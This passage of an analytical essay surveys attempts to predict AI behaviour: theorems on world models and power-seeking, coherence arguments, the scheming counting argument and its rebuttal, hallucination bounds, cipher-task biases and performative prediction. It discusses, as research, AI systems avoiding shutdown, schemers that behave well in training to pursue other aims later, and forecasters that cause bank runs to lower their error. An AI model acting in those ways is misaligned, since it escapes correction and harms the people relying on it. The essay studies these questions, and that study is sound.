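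The theorem assumes competence at every goal, which no real system has. Richens and colleagues therefore also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to any of them. The reconstruction still worked, and its average error fell as the depth of goals the agents could handle increased, at about the rate in the formula.

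The original proof also assumes a system that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, but chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to systems that choose randomly and to environments that the system sees only in part. With random choices, δ has to be below one half, because a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the red and blue buttons can still do at least half as well as the best robot, and you can learn nothing from which button it presses. The guarantee is also somewhat weaker. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the error can be up to about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a system that never chooses at random.

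The theorem also applies to tools, because its proof does not depend on who carries out the actions. It covers a program that displays the best next move, receives the result and displays another move, if a person who followed its advice would succeed often enough. A navigation program that can handle any multi-stop trip must therefore contain the equivalent of a map, whatever its design. This competence prediction is substantive, and it does not require the program to want anything.

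But a tool that advises people rarely works in an environment where every state can be reached from every other. People can't unread a plan or undo a flood. The theorem also covers only what information a system contains, not how the system uses it. Yudkowsky imagined an impossible book of regulations with a rule for every situation. That book would pass the test if it also had rules for every goal. You could reconstruct the world from it, even though it never forecasts anything.

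The result does not hold for one-step tasks, which are closer to what most tools do. Richens and colleagues proved that a system can be perfect at choosing actions for their immediate results while its choices reveal nothing about how likely those results are. If such a system always pulls the left lever to get a coin, you know that the left lever is at least as good as the right, but both might pay out 1% of the time or 99%. A spam filter or a program that picks the better of two photographs can therefore be perfect at its task without giving anyone grounds to infer that it has a model of the world.

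One-step systems can still have such a model. A language model has a model of text by construction, and Karnofsky's imagined tool relied on a predictor. The converse of the theorem matters more for tools like these. Given an accurate model, one can work out a good strategy for any well-defined objective without further contact with the environment, so a good predictor already contains most of what an agent would need.

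### Three endings against one

Yudkowsky's argument relies on the claim that, for most target outcomes, a strong plan includes gaining power and avoiding shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim.

Suppose a game has two opening moves. Moving left ends the game at once, while moving right lets the player choose any of three other endings. A perfect player chooses the ending with the highest reward. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each ending has a 1/4 chance of carrying the highest. Three of the four lie to the right, so moving right is optimal with probability 3/4, whatever the shape of the distribution. With 99 endings on the right, the probability would be 99/100.

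The paper defines the power of a position as, roughly, the best reward a player can get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this average is 1/2 on the left and 3/4 on the right, so moving right is both the power-seeking move and the one that is usually best. The power-seeking move is not always usually best, however. In one of the paper's examples, it is best for only a third of reward functions, because for the others it is a detour. A switched-off machine is stuck in a single state, like the player who moves left. For most reward functions, a perfect player who cares about long-run average reward will therefore avoid being switched off, and Pac-Man will avoid the ghost.

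Everything in the example depends on where the rewards come from:

| How the rewards arise | Probability that keeping three endings open is best |
|---|---|
| All four independent, same distribution | 0.75 |
| As above, but the three endings on the right always share one reward | 0.50 |
| Right: uniform from 0 to 1. Left: uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 0.53 |
| Right: uniform from 0 to 1. Left: always 0.9 | 0.27 |
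| Developers always give the left ending the highest reward | 0 |

The second row describes a player whose goal does not depend on which of the three endings occurs. In the last row, the developers have trained a machine to stop when it has finished.

Turner and colleagues knew that results of this sort depend on the distribution, so they stated their theorem without assuming one. Any four rewards, say 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the endings in 24 ways. The 10 is on the right in 18 of these and on the left in 6. A similar majority exists for any other set of rewards, including the set that a careful developer has chosen. A developer who put the 10 on the left is not a counterexample, because that assignment is one of the 6.

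This makes the theorem very general but hard to use for prediction. Each of the 24 assignments counts equally. To conclude that a real system will probably move right, you need to believe that its developers are about as likely to pick any one assignment as any other, and developers don't choose rewards at random. The paper notes that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but may find this hard. The theorem also covers only perfect players in finite environments that they can observe fully.

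For a tool that displays plans, the theorem applies to the plans. Suppose a bridge program finds the best plan for some scoring rule. For most scoring rules, in the paper's sense of "most", the plan will have the crew keep their options open, so the power goes to the crew. Switching the program off after it has printed the plan doesn't affect the bridge, so the theorem gives the program no reason to resist. The program would have a reason only if it expected to give further advice and scored plans by what would happen after that advice.

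Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that the player be perfect. The player only has to be retargetable, which means that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Their Pac-Man example has three possible endings, which are death, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death has the highest value in two of them and a surviving outcome does in four, so twice as many settings keep Pac-Man alive as send him into the ghost.

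The retargetability criterion covers even a program that picks an ending by rolling a die, which nobody would describe as seeking anything, but not one that always moves left. The paper suggests that better training methods produce more retargetable systems, and illustrates this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. DeepMind's early DQN algorithm couldn't leave the first room, so no choice of reward could redirect it to other rooms. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, probably could learn to go wherever the rewards were. If the suggestion is right, systems tend to meet the theorem's main premise, retargetability, as they become more capable.

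By that standard a chatbot is about as retargetable as software can be, since each user's request redirects it. But the request redirects its text, and the paper treats systems as less concerning and less useful if people can retarget them only over actions, not over final outcomes. Such a count can also mean very little. Suppose a chatbot has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and its answers can be up to 100 tokens long. Answers of exactly 100 tokens outnumber all the shorter ones by about 50,000 to 1. If we assign rewards to answers at random, the answer with the highest reward will almost certainly be 100 tokens of gibberish. The mathematics is the same as in the game, but we can't infer anything about chatbots from it, because nobody trains one on random rewards.

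### Whether useful power means wanted power

Turner has since sharply criticised his own theorems. The 2022 paper already warned, in a footnote, that a reward function may not describe what a trained system is trying to do. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, went much further and argued that reward in modern training is a number that controls how strongly each example changes the network's weights. A system rewarded for certain behaviour tends to repeat it, but whether the system has learned to pursue reward, or anything else, in new circumstances is a separate question. He wrote that confusing the two had led him to waste thousands of hours proving theorems about power, and called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments."

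The theorem is still mathematically valid, but Turner withdrew the link between its optimal agent, which by definition maximises the reward, and a trained network, which may not. Restoring that link would require showing what kind of agent training produces.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) disputes a different step. He separates the claim that power would help an agent reach almost any goal from the claim that agents will pursue power. Bostrom combined the two, and Thorstad also cites J. Dmitri Gallow for separating them. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The case for catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering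 humanity. Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish this.

A defender of the theorems could reply that Thorstad's scruples belong in his reward function. A perfect player with those scruples wouldn't rob banks either, and would fall in the minority the theorem allows for. So the dispute is again about which reward functions are likely, which the theorem leaves open by design.

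Thorstad thinks that systems with decent scruples are more likely than critics suppose, and he cites language models as part of his evidence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad presented this scenario to GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, and it refused because the point of curing cancer is to reduce suffering. This shows that a model trained on human writing can identify what people would object to. It shows less about what a planner would choose, since answering a question about a hypothetical machine differs from searching through a million treatment plans. The evidence also covers only one family of systems with one kind of training data, and a planner trained only on molecular simulations would have had no chance to learn why tumours are bad.

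### Whether consistency leads to goals

Yudkowsky also hoped to infer goals from competence by arguing that a competent system's choices would be consistent, unlike the fruit trades in his example, which end in a loss. According to the theorems behind this idea, known as coherence arguments, a system without such inconsistencies acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score.

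Rohin Shah objected that knowing a system maximises some score doesn't help predict its behaviour, because every possible behaviour maximises some score. For example, a creature that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximises a score that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) makes two replies. First, coherence may make some behaviours much more likely than others even if it rules none out. Second, the twitching creature is consistent only if it actually values its twitches. If it twitches because two other preferences conflict, there is still pressure on it to change, even though an observer could describe it as maximising a score.

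Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 membership gave. One can invent a preference that explains these choices, but if the program weighs money differently from one decision to the next, its owner will want to fix it. Grace guesses that such fixes usually leave a system with a more consistent version of its earlier preferences, so that it pushes harder toward some outcome. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is, though it evidently hasn't been strong enough to make humans consistent.

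For tools, much depends on what the preferences are about. Suppose a route planner prefers route A to B, B to C and C to A. Its developers will repair it, and the repaired program will rank routes consistently without wanting anyone to drive them. Grace allows that the arguments may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences, although its makers' preferences would probably create a similar pressure. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also argues that the "goal-directedness" coherence arguments favour may not be the kind that creates danger. Coherence still supports the vague prediction that capable tools will contradict themselves less, so Shah's objection does not prove that coherence predicts nothing.

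### Counting the goals that fit the training

The last of these arguments starts from the fact that a system's behaviour during training does not fully determine what it will do afterwards. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith uses the term "schemer" for a model that behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other aim it has for later. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, would give a schemer a reason to behave well. So among the possible models that do well in training, there are in some sense more schemers than non-schemers. The argument concludes that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

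Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this argument in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, and Turner quotes an early version at length. They used an argument of the same form to reach a false conclusion, that training a network on addition should nearly always produce one that memorises its examples instead of learning to add. A network that has learned to add must give one particular answer to each new problem, while one that has only memorised its examples can give any answer, so there are vastly more networks of the second kind.

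Two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999 can have 19,999 different sums, so the average rule among all those that fit the training examples gets one unseen problem in 19,999 right. The share of these rules that get more than half of the unseen problems right is too small for ordinary high-precision software to calculate. Yet when Caballero and colleagues trained a network on four-digit addition in 2022, it learned to solve problems it had not seen. Textbooks once warned against very large models because most of the rules that fit the training examples fail on new ones, but the success of deep learning showed that the textbooks were wrong.

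Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who has also made counting arguments, conceded that one cannot count functions in this way. He replied that his arguments had always concerned either settings of the network's weights or a weighting of programs by their length, like the one in AIXI. Turner rejected both alternatives. He argued that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to say how much of it leads to scheming, and Hubinger agreed. Turner also argued that AIXI's weighting has nothing to do with neural networks.

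Belrose and Pope show that a bare count of functions is worthless as evidence. We can't infer from their example whether training would produce a schemer or an honest model, and they don't claim that we can. In the addition experiment, researchers can use unseen problems to test whether the network has learned the rule. But a schemer and an honest model give the same answers to everything that resembles their training, so testing them on similar problems can't distinguish them. Honesty may or may not be simpler to learn than scheming. Removing a bad argument for scheming leaves the question open, which is still a large change for anyone who thought scheming was the default.

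Carlsmith's count also compares different long-term aims, so it assumes that the system has one, which may not be true of a tool. A model with no aim beyond the current answer falls outside the schemer class, however many aims a schemer could have. Turner similarly denied that text prediction followed by light training on human ratings would produce a schemer by accident, and he said that AI systems become far easier to use as tools if we stop expecting schemers. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. When a reader asked about models that spend a very long time learning by trial and error to achieve outcomes in rich environments, he answered that this could be a very bad idea, because people who train for agency might well get it.

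### Why the same count is worth different amounts in different networks

The network that learned addition had an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. Whether we can learn anything from counting possible goals depends on this bias, which depends partly on the architecture. Even a network small enough to work out on paper shows that the architecture affects the bias.

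Suppose a program has to learn when to recommend an umbrella. It has two inputs, whether it is raining and whether it is the weekend, and each is +1 for yes and −1 for no. In the training data, the answer is yes on a rainy weekday and no on a dry weekday or a dry weekend. The data include no rainy weekends, so two rules fit: recommend an umbrella whenever it rains, or only when it rains on a weekday. A person who counts rules will say that the program is as likely as not to recommend an umbrella on a rainy weekend.

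The program could also be a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a third number, the offset, and outputs yes if the total is positive. If the two weights and the offset are drawn at random many times from a standard normal distribution, about 71% of the draws that fit the three training examples give answers that depend only on rain. This simple rule works whenever the weight on rain is larger than the absolute values of the other two numbers combined, whereas the weekend exception works only if all three numbers are in a fairly delicate balance.

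That looks like a natural preference for simple rules, but a small change to the neuron can strengthen it or destroy it:

| Design of the neuron | Draws that fit the data and say yes on a rainy weekend |
|---|---|
| Two weights and an offset | 71% |
| Two weights, no offset | 100% |
| Two weights, an offset and a weight on the product of the inputs | 50% |

Without the offset, the neuron can't represent the weekend exception. With the extra weight on the product, all 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no inputs are equally likely, so you can't predict the rainy weekend from the training data. The three neurons have the same training data and their weights come from the same distribution, so someone who knew everything about the task but didn't know the design couldn't tell which of the three predictions to make.

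The 71% comes from drawing weights at random. Real training changes the weights step by step and adds its own biases, so the figure does not estimate anything about a chatbot. The example does show what repairing the counting argument would require. Turner thinks its defenders would have to estimate how much of the space of weights leads to scheming, and that they would therefore have to consider how many ways a network can implement each behaviour as well as what the behaviour is. For a neuron with three numbers, the calculation takes a page of geometry. Nobody can yet do it for a large transformer, and a design that nobody has built has no space of weights to measure.

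## Predictions drawn from the training objective

One can often guess what developers will train an AI system to do before anyone builds it. Whatever replaces the transformer may well start by learning to predict existing text, as today's language models do. One can therefore also predict behaviour by working out what any system that predicts text accurately would do, whatever its architecture.

Suppose a phrase in the training text is followed by "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, a system that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.611, the lowest possible. One that gives it 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.765. Any system within 0.01 of the minimum must give "yes" a probability between about 0.63 and 0.76, and you can calculate this range without knowing anything about how the system works internally.

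A low average over a whole training set guarantees less. A system can average 0.01 above the minimum by being slightly wrong everywhere, or by being perfect on 999 prompts in 1,000 and giving the correct continuation of the last one about 1/22,000 of the probability it should have. The objective therefore constrains behaviour tightly in common situations, loosely in rare ones, and not at all in situations the training text never covers.

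### Simulators and predictors

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators*, an essay about what training on prediction alone would eventually produce. It covers any model trained this way, whatever its architecture and whether its data are words, pixels or game states. janus thought the older categories of agent, oracle and tool all fitted such a model badly.

Suppose, for example, that you train one chess system to win, as DeepMind did with MuZero, and another to predict the next move in records of human games. If you show both a game in which White has been playing terribly, the first will choose a good move for White. The second, if it predicts well, will probably predict another blunder. The second system has no single level of chess skill, because it plays as well as the person whose game it is continuing.

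janus called the model a simulator and the characters that appear in its text simulacra. A predictor can continue the speech of a character with any goal and any level of skill up to the predictor's own limit, so you can't infer the model's goals from the character's. A villain in a story may scheme to stay alive while the model that writes him predicts his death in the next paragraph. janus also saw no reason for training to make a model steer what it reads, since during this kind of training the model never writes any of the text that it has to predict.

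Yudkowsky objected to the picture in 2023, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The person who wrote the page chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A program could imitate the page by choosing two primes itself and printing their product before them. The result would look perfect, but the program would do very badly in training, because the real page nearly always contains a different product. To get a low penalty, a system has to spread its probability over the possible products and then, once it has seen the product, find the factors, which for large primes is far harder than writing the page.

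Yudkowsky concluded that training on human text does not limit a system to human intelligence. He argued that predicting such text is harder than being a human, and thought it would be surprising if a system that learned to do it ended up thinking as people do.

A commenter on the essay replied that you can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function would favour. People would also benefit from predicting lottery numbers, but that doesn't mean they can. The commenter argued that what a predictor learns depends on how it allocates its limited computation, which depends on its architecture. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the claim that a model of human text can't exceed the humans who wrote it. The commenter accepted that conclusion but not all of his reasoning.

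Tasks that GPT models can't do, such as factoring products of large primes, support the commenter on the narrower point. Yudkowsky himself said that GPT models obviously would not factor them. The example removes a supposed limit on ability, but it does not show that any particular ability will appear.

### Whether every design can reach the limit

Because the training objective sets no ceiling on ability, others predict that a system trained on it would in the limit become a superhuman general intelligence. Much of what people write describes the world, including the results of experiments and the events of a particular day. They argue that a system would have to learn how the world works to predict all of this text with ever smaller error.

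One reader objected that some plausible architectures cannot reach this limit no matter how they are trained. GPT-3 can take only a limited number of steps per token, and because its network and text window are finite, it can be in only a finite number of states. Another participant pointed out that a finite machine can run any program if it has enough paper for notes, but added that ordinary training was unlikely to teach a model to use notes that way. The argument's proponent agreed that architecture could be an obstacle but thought GPT-3's limits were specific to that model.

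Both sides were right, because the proponent was describing what perfect prediction would require and the reader was describing what a given machine can do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a machine's limits that is simple enough to prove. A trigram model, the dominant type of language model in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the previous two. If it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", it must treat the two alike because both end in "out of". If it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much data it has and however well it is trained.

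Even a model that predicted its training text perfectly would learn only what the text contains. People know many things they have never written down, and different worlds could have produced the same text.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

The method works much better for predicting a rate of error than a level of intelligence. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a well-calibrated language model must state certain kinds of plausible falsehood, known as hallucinations, at a certain rate, whatever its architecture.

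A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30% of them. Kalai and Vempala applied this idea to pieces of information. Roughly, the statements that a calibrated model generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text.

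Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, which no one could work out from other facts. Let M be the share of training documents whose fact appears in no other document, C the model's departure from perfect calibration, and n the number of documents. In at least 99% of cases:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

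The use of M is based on an estimation method that Alan Turing devised. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if half of the posts about lunch report a fact found nowhere else, about half of future posts will report facts that the model has never seen. A calibrated model must therefore assign about half of its probability to unseen statements. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the model can't distinguish them from the true ones.

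With a million documents, M at 0.5, C at 0.02 and one fact for every 100,000 possible falsehoods, the hallucination rate has to be at least 0.47.

The proof assumes that the world does not change, training documents contain no errors, each document contains at most one fact, and there is no prompt. Most of these assumptions make things easier for the model than they are in real life. The most important assumption is that all unseen statements look equally likely after training. This fails if, for example, some people have the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit and guess correctly. The proof also needs there to be far more falsehoods than facts. A version with weaker assumptions has an error term that grows with the number of documents, and *Innovation* (2026) notes that this version becomes uninformative once the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen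 statements.

The bound does not cover some of the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent the titles of academic articles, because most real titles appear in many places. They also see none for mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules a model could learn. They think a different architecture might reduce both kinds of error.

### Questions, and the option of not answering

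People usually ask chatbots questions, and a chatbot can say that it doesn't know. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to cover both. Each question in their model has one correct answer, which nature picks at random, and "I don't know" is never an error. Let S be the fraction of training examples that contain the only answer to their question, W the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N the number of examples, and δ the model's miscalibration. With a probability of at least 99%:

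error rate ≥ S − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, W is 364. The earlier bound gives no information here, since its third term alone is 300/364, or about 0.82. Here is what the new one gives when S is 0.2 and the model is perfectly calibrated:

| Training examples about birthdays | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | no bound |
| 1,000,000 | 7.7% |
| 100,000,000 | 18.0% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 19.3% |

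This lower bound on the error rate could not be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that at least one calibrated learning method has an error rate of at most about S, which is 20.1% for 100 million examples.

To see why training on prediction leads to calibration, suppose we take every answer to which the model gives more than a certain probability, raise all those probabilities by the same small percentage, and rescale so that the total is still one. If this would lower the average penalty, training has not finished. Once no such adjustment helps in either direction, the calibration error δ is zero. The architecture matters here only in that the network must be able to make roughly this adjustment, which is a very mild requirement.

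OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit the theory. The model was well calibrated after learning to predict text, but became less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its answers receive.

A model can escape the bound by abstaining. A program that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise prints "I don't know" never hallucinates. But it predicts text poorly, because people don't respond to most things by saying they don't know. By the theorem, any model that avoids these errors must be badly calibrated in the sense of δ. So the bound applies to a model trained on prediction alone, and whether a finished chatbot hallucinates depends on what its developers did after that training.

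Kalai and colleagues have an explanation for why it often still does. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores nothing. They suggest telling the model that a wrong answer loses, say, nine points. With that penalty, even a guess with an 80% chance of being right scores −1 on average, so abstaining is better.

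This second argument also leaves the network unspecified, but its prediction for the same network changes with the marking scheme. Someone who knew only that a future system "answers questions" could not tell which behaviour to expect.

Architecture can add errors beyond the statistical minimum. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. One difficulty is that these models receive words as tokens rather than as individual letters, which cannot be inferred from the objective of predicting text.

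### Likely answers and unlikely ones

Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for predictions derived from a theory before the facts were known. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) came closer to this in *Embers of Autoregression* than anyone did in that exchange. They asked what habits a system would pick up from predicting the next word of internet text, then looked for those habits in tasks that seem unrelated to next-word prediction.

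The approach comes from the study of animals and people. A bird called Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, so one would expect it to remember places well. It does remember places better than the scrub jay, a related bird that relies much less on buried seeds.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. They also predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer, and, to a lesser extent, when the question is a likely piece of text.

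The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence for each possible answer with how common that answer is. Suppose a model is decoding a word, and its reading of the code favours the right word over a wrong one by 10 to 1. If the wrong word is 100 times more common in text, the combined odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. If the right word is 100 times more common, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Frequency would stop mattering only if the model could read the code with certainty.

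To test this, McCoy and colleagues used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" They took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped some of the words for unlikely words of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make the sentences even less likely. Although the method of decoding is the same for every sentence, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most likely sentences correctly and only 13% of the least likely.

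They found similar gaps elsewhere:

| Task given to GPT-4 | Accuracy in the likely case | Accuracy in the unlikely case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13, by how likely the answer is | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words, by how likely the answer is | 97% | 53% |
| Encode with a shift of 13, by how likely the input is | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, common or rare version | 42% | 23% |

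Many of the mistakes were fluent sentences. For example, GPT-4 decoded a message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when the correct text was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

These claims are about which of two cases is harder. McCoy and colleagues did not say that language models can't do the tasks, and they expected better prompts to raise the scores.

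A harder test came a year later, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a preview version on some of the same tasks. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used more tokens of hidden reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

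o1's performance gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared at first, but it came back when the tasks became harder. For example, o1 was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than reverse alphabetical order once every word on the list began with "i". It was almost always right on acronyms, but still used far more tokens on the rare version. These results fit a system trained for both prediction and reasoning, although OpenAI had not published the details of o1's training.

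According to *Strategy-Induct* (2026), Prabhakar and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B handled the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13 well but were less accurate on others. *Strategy-Induct* tested a way of generating instructions that spell out a strategy for the task, and its gains were larger on the less common shifts. In terms of the Bayes example, a clear procedure strengthens the evidence, so how common the answer is matters less.

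*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) isolates this habit by giving small Google and Meta models strings of random letters, which contain no encoded message, and asking for the cipher shift. No shift fits a random string better than any other, so any steady preference for one has to come from the model.

McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions without using any details of the transformer. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both transformers, so their results can't show that another architecture would behave the same way. McCoy and colleagues themselves count architecture as a third influence, alongside the task and the data. The strength of the effect also depends on how well a model can read the code, which depends partly on the model's design. It is equally uncertain whether other architectures would share other failures, such as the "reversal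 curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't supply "B is A".

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A model's prediction about a page of text does not change the text, but people read many forecasts and act on them, which can change the outcome. In such cases, two systems can minimise the same error and still behave very differently.

Suppose a tool-style AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and nervous customers read the forecast. The run then happens with probability 0.25 + 0.6p. If the forecast is 0, a quarter of such banks have a run, and if it is 1, 85% do. The penalty is the squared error, (outcome − p)², where the outcome is 1 for a run and 0 otherwise. Its expected value works out as:

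0.25 + 0.1p − 0.2p²

Three different systems could fairly be said to minimise this error. The first learns once from old data, gathered while every forecast was 0.5. Runs happened in 55% of those cases, so it reports 0.55, but that forecast raises the rate to 58%. The second system retrains on the new data, reports 0.58, and repeats the process. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap, and the forecasts settle at 0.625, where the forecast matches the actual rate of runs. The third system accounts for its own influence on the rate when it chooses p, and reports 1.

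| How the system minimises error | Forecast | Chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns once from old data | 0.55 | 58% | 0.245 |
| Keeps relearning from new data | 0.625 | 62.5% | 0.234 |
| Optimises over its own influence | 1 | 85% | 0.15 |

The third system has by far the lowest error because it causes bank runs, though all it does is publish a number. It is also badly calibrated, since it makes predictions with certainty and is wrong 15% of the time. Lowering the error tends to make a model calibrated when the text is fixed, but here it makes calibration worse because a system can make the world easier to predict.

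Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They call a forecasting rule performatively stable if it is the best response to the data that its own use produces, as 0.625 is here. A performatively optimal rule has the lowest error when each rule is judged on the data its own use produces, as 1 does here. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) states that the optimal rule never has a higher error than a stable one.

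Perdomo and colleagues also found conditions under which retraining leads to a stable rule with nearly the lowest possible error. The gap between the stable rule and the rule with the lowest error depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. In the rows below, I keep the stable forecast at 0.625 and change only how much the chance of a run rises as the forecast goes from 0 to 1.

| Rise in the chance of a run | Stable forecast | Forecast with the lowest error | Chance of a run under the latter |
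|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.625 | 62.5% |
| 20 percentage points | 0.625 | 0.667 | 63.3% |
| 40 percentage points | 0.625 | 0.875 | 72.5% |
| 60 percentage points | 0.625 | 1 | 85% |

Which kind of system you have matters a great deal when people pay close attention to the forecasts, but hardly at all when they mostly ignore them.

Retraining can even lead to the worst forecast available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives conditions under which methods that look for a stable rule end up with the highest error instead of the lowest. This happens in the bank example if the chance of a run is changed slightly, to 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining then settles at a forecast of 0.5, which has an expected error of 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 tie for the lowest, at 0.2. A system that exploits its influence could therefore do equally well by making runs rare or by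 making them common. Even if you knew its objective exactly and knew that it was exploiting its influence, you could not tell which it would do.

To choose among these predictions, you need to know how the system learns. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a method eventually reaches stability if it learns as data arrive and its average error eventually comes close to that of the best fixed rule, judged on the same data. This holds for any network architecture. Such a method compares rules only on the data it received, not on the data another rule would have produced, so it does not reward the system for causing a run.

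Training on existing text is safer still in this respect, because the model's predictions have no effect on the text. One reader of the argument about the limits of language models worried that a powerful model might persuade people to give it more computing power, since this would reduce its error. A model might do this, but training would not select for it, because the model would gain no advantage in training. This no longer holds once developers train a model on conversations that its own answers have shaped. Any plan for a safe superhuman forecaster, such as Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a predictor without goals, also has to ensure that the model's predictions don't affect its training data.

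Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed how a change in training can bring out such influence. Systems such as content recommenders can raise their scores either by learning what users like or by changing which users they have and what those users like. A system trained with an ordinary learning method may never learn to do the second. Krueger and colleagues added meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the system learns according to how well it then performs.

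The bank example shows how an outer process of this sort could matter. Suppose the process tries two copies of the forecaster for a while, one that reports 0.55 and one that reports 0.9, and keeps whichever has the lower error. The first has an expected error of 0.245. The second makes bank runs more common and has an expected error of 0.178, so the process keeps it. Nobody has told either copy to influence anything, and the scoring rule is still squared error.

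In a simulated recommendation system, Krueger and colleagues found that strong meta-learners improved their performance by shifting their own inputs. They also built simple tests for this behaviour. Systems that used meta-learning or Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, sometimes failed these tests, but both passed when the researchers added a countermeasure to the training.

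## Predictions drawn from how a transformer computes

The architecture partly determines how a system gets from a question to an answer, which the training objective does not specify. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and can continue a long calculation only in the text it writes, so it can work out only a limited amount without writing. When it solves a problem that takes a lot of planning, some of that planning should therefore appear in its chain of thought.

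### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row with balls A, B, C, D and E under them, in that order. Someone reads out a list of swaps and asks where ball E ends up. Swapping the contents of cups 1 and 3 gives CBADE. Swapping 3 and 5 then gives CBEDA, and swapping 2 and 4 gives CDEBA, so E is under cup 3.

A person working alone makes one update per swap, so a thousand swaps take a thousand updates. A large team can be quicker by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one rearrangement is left. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while a transformer that has to answer immediately has the same number of layers for every list.

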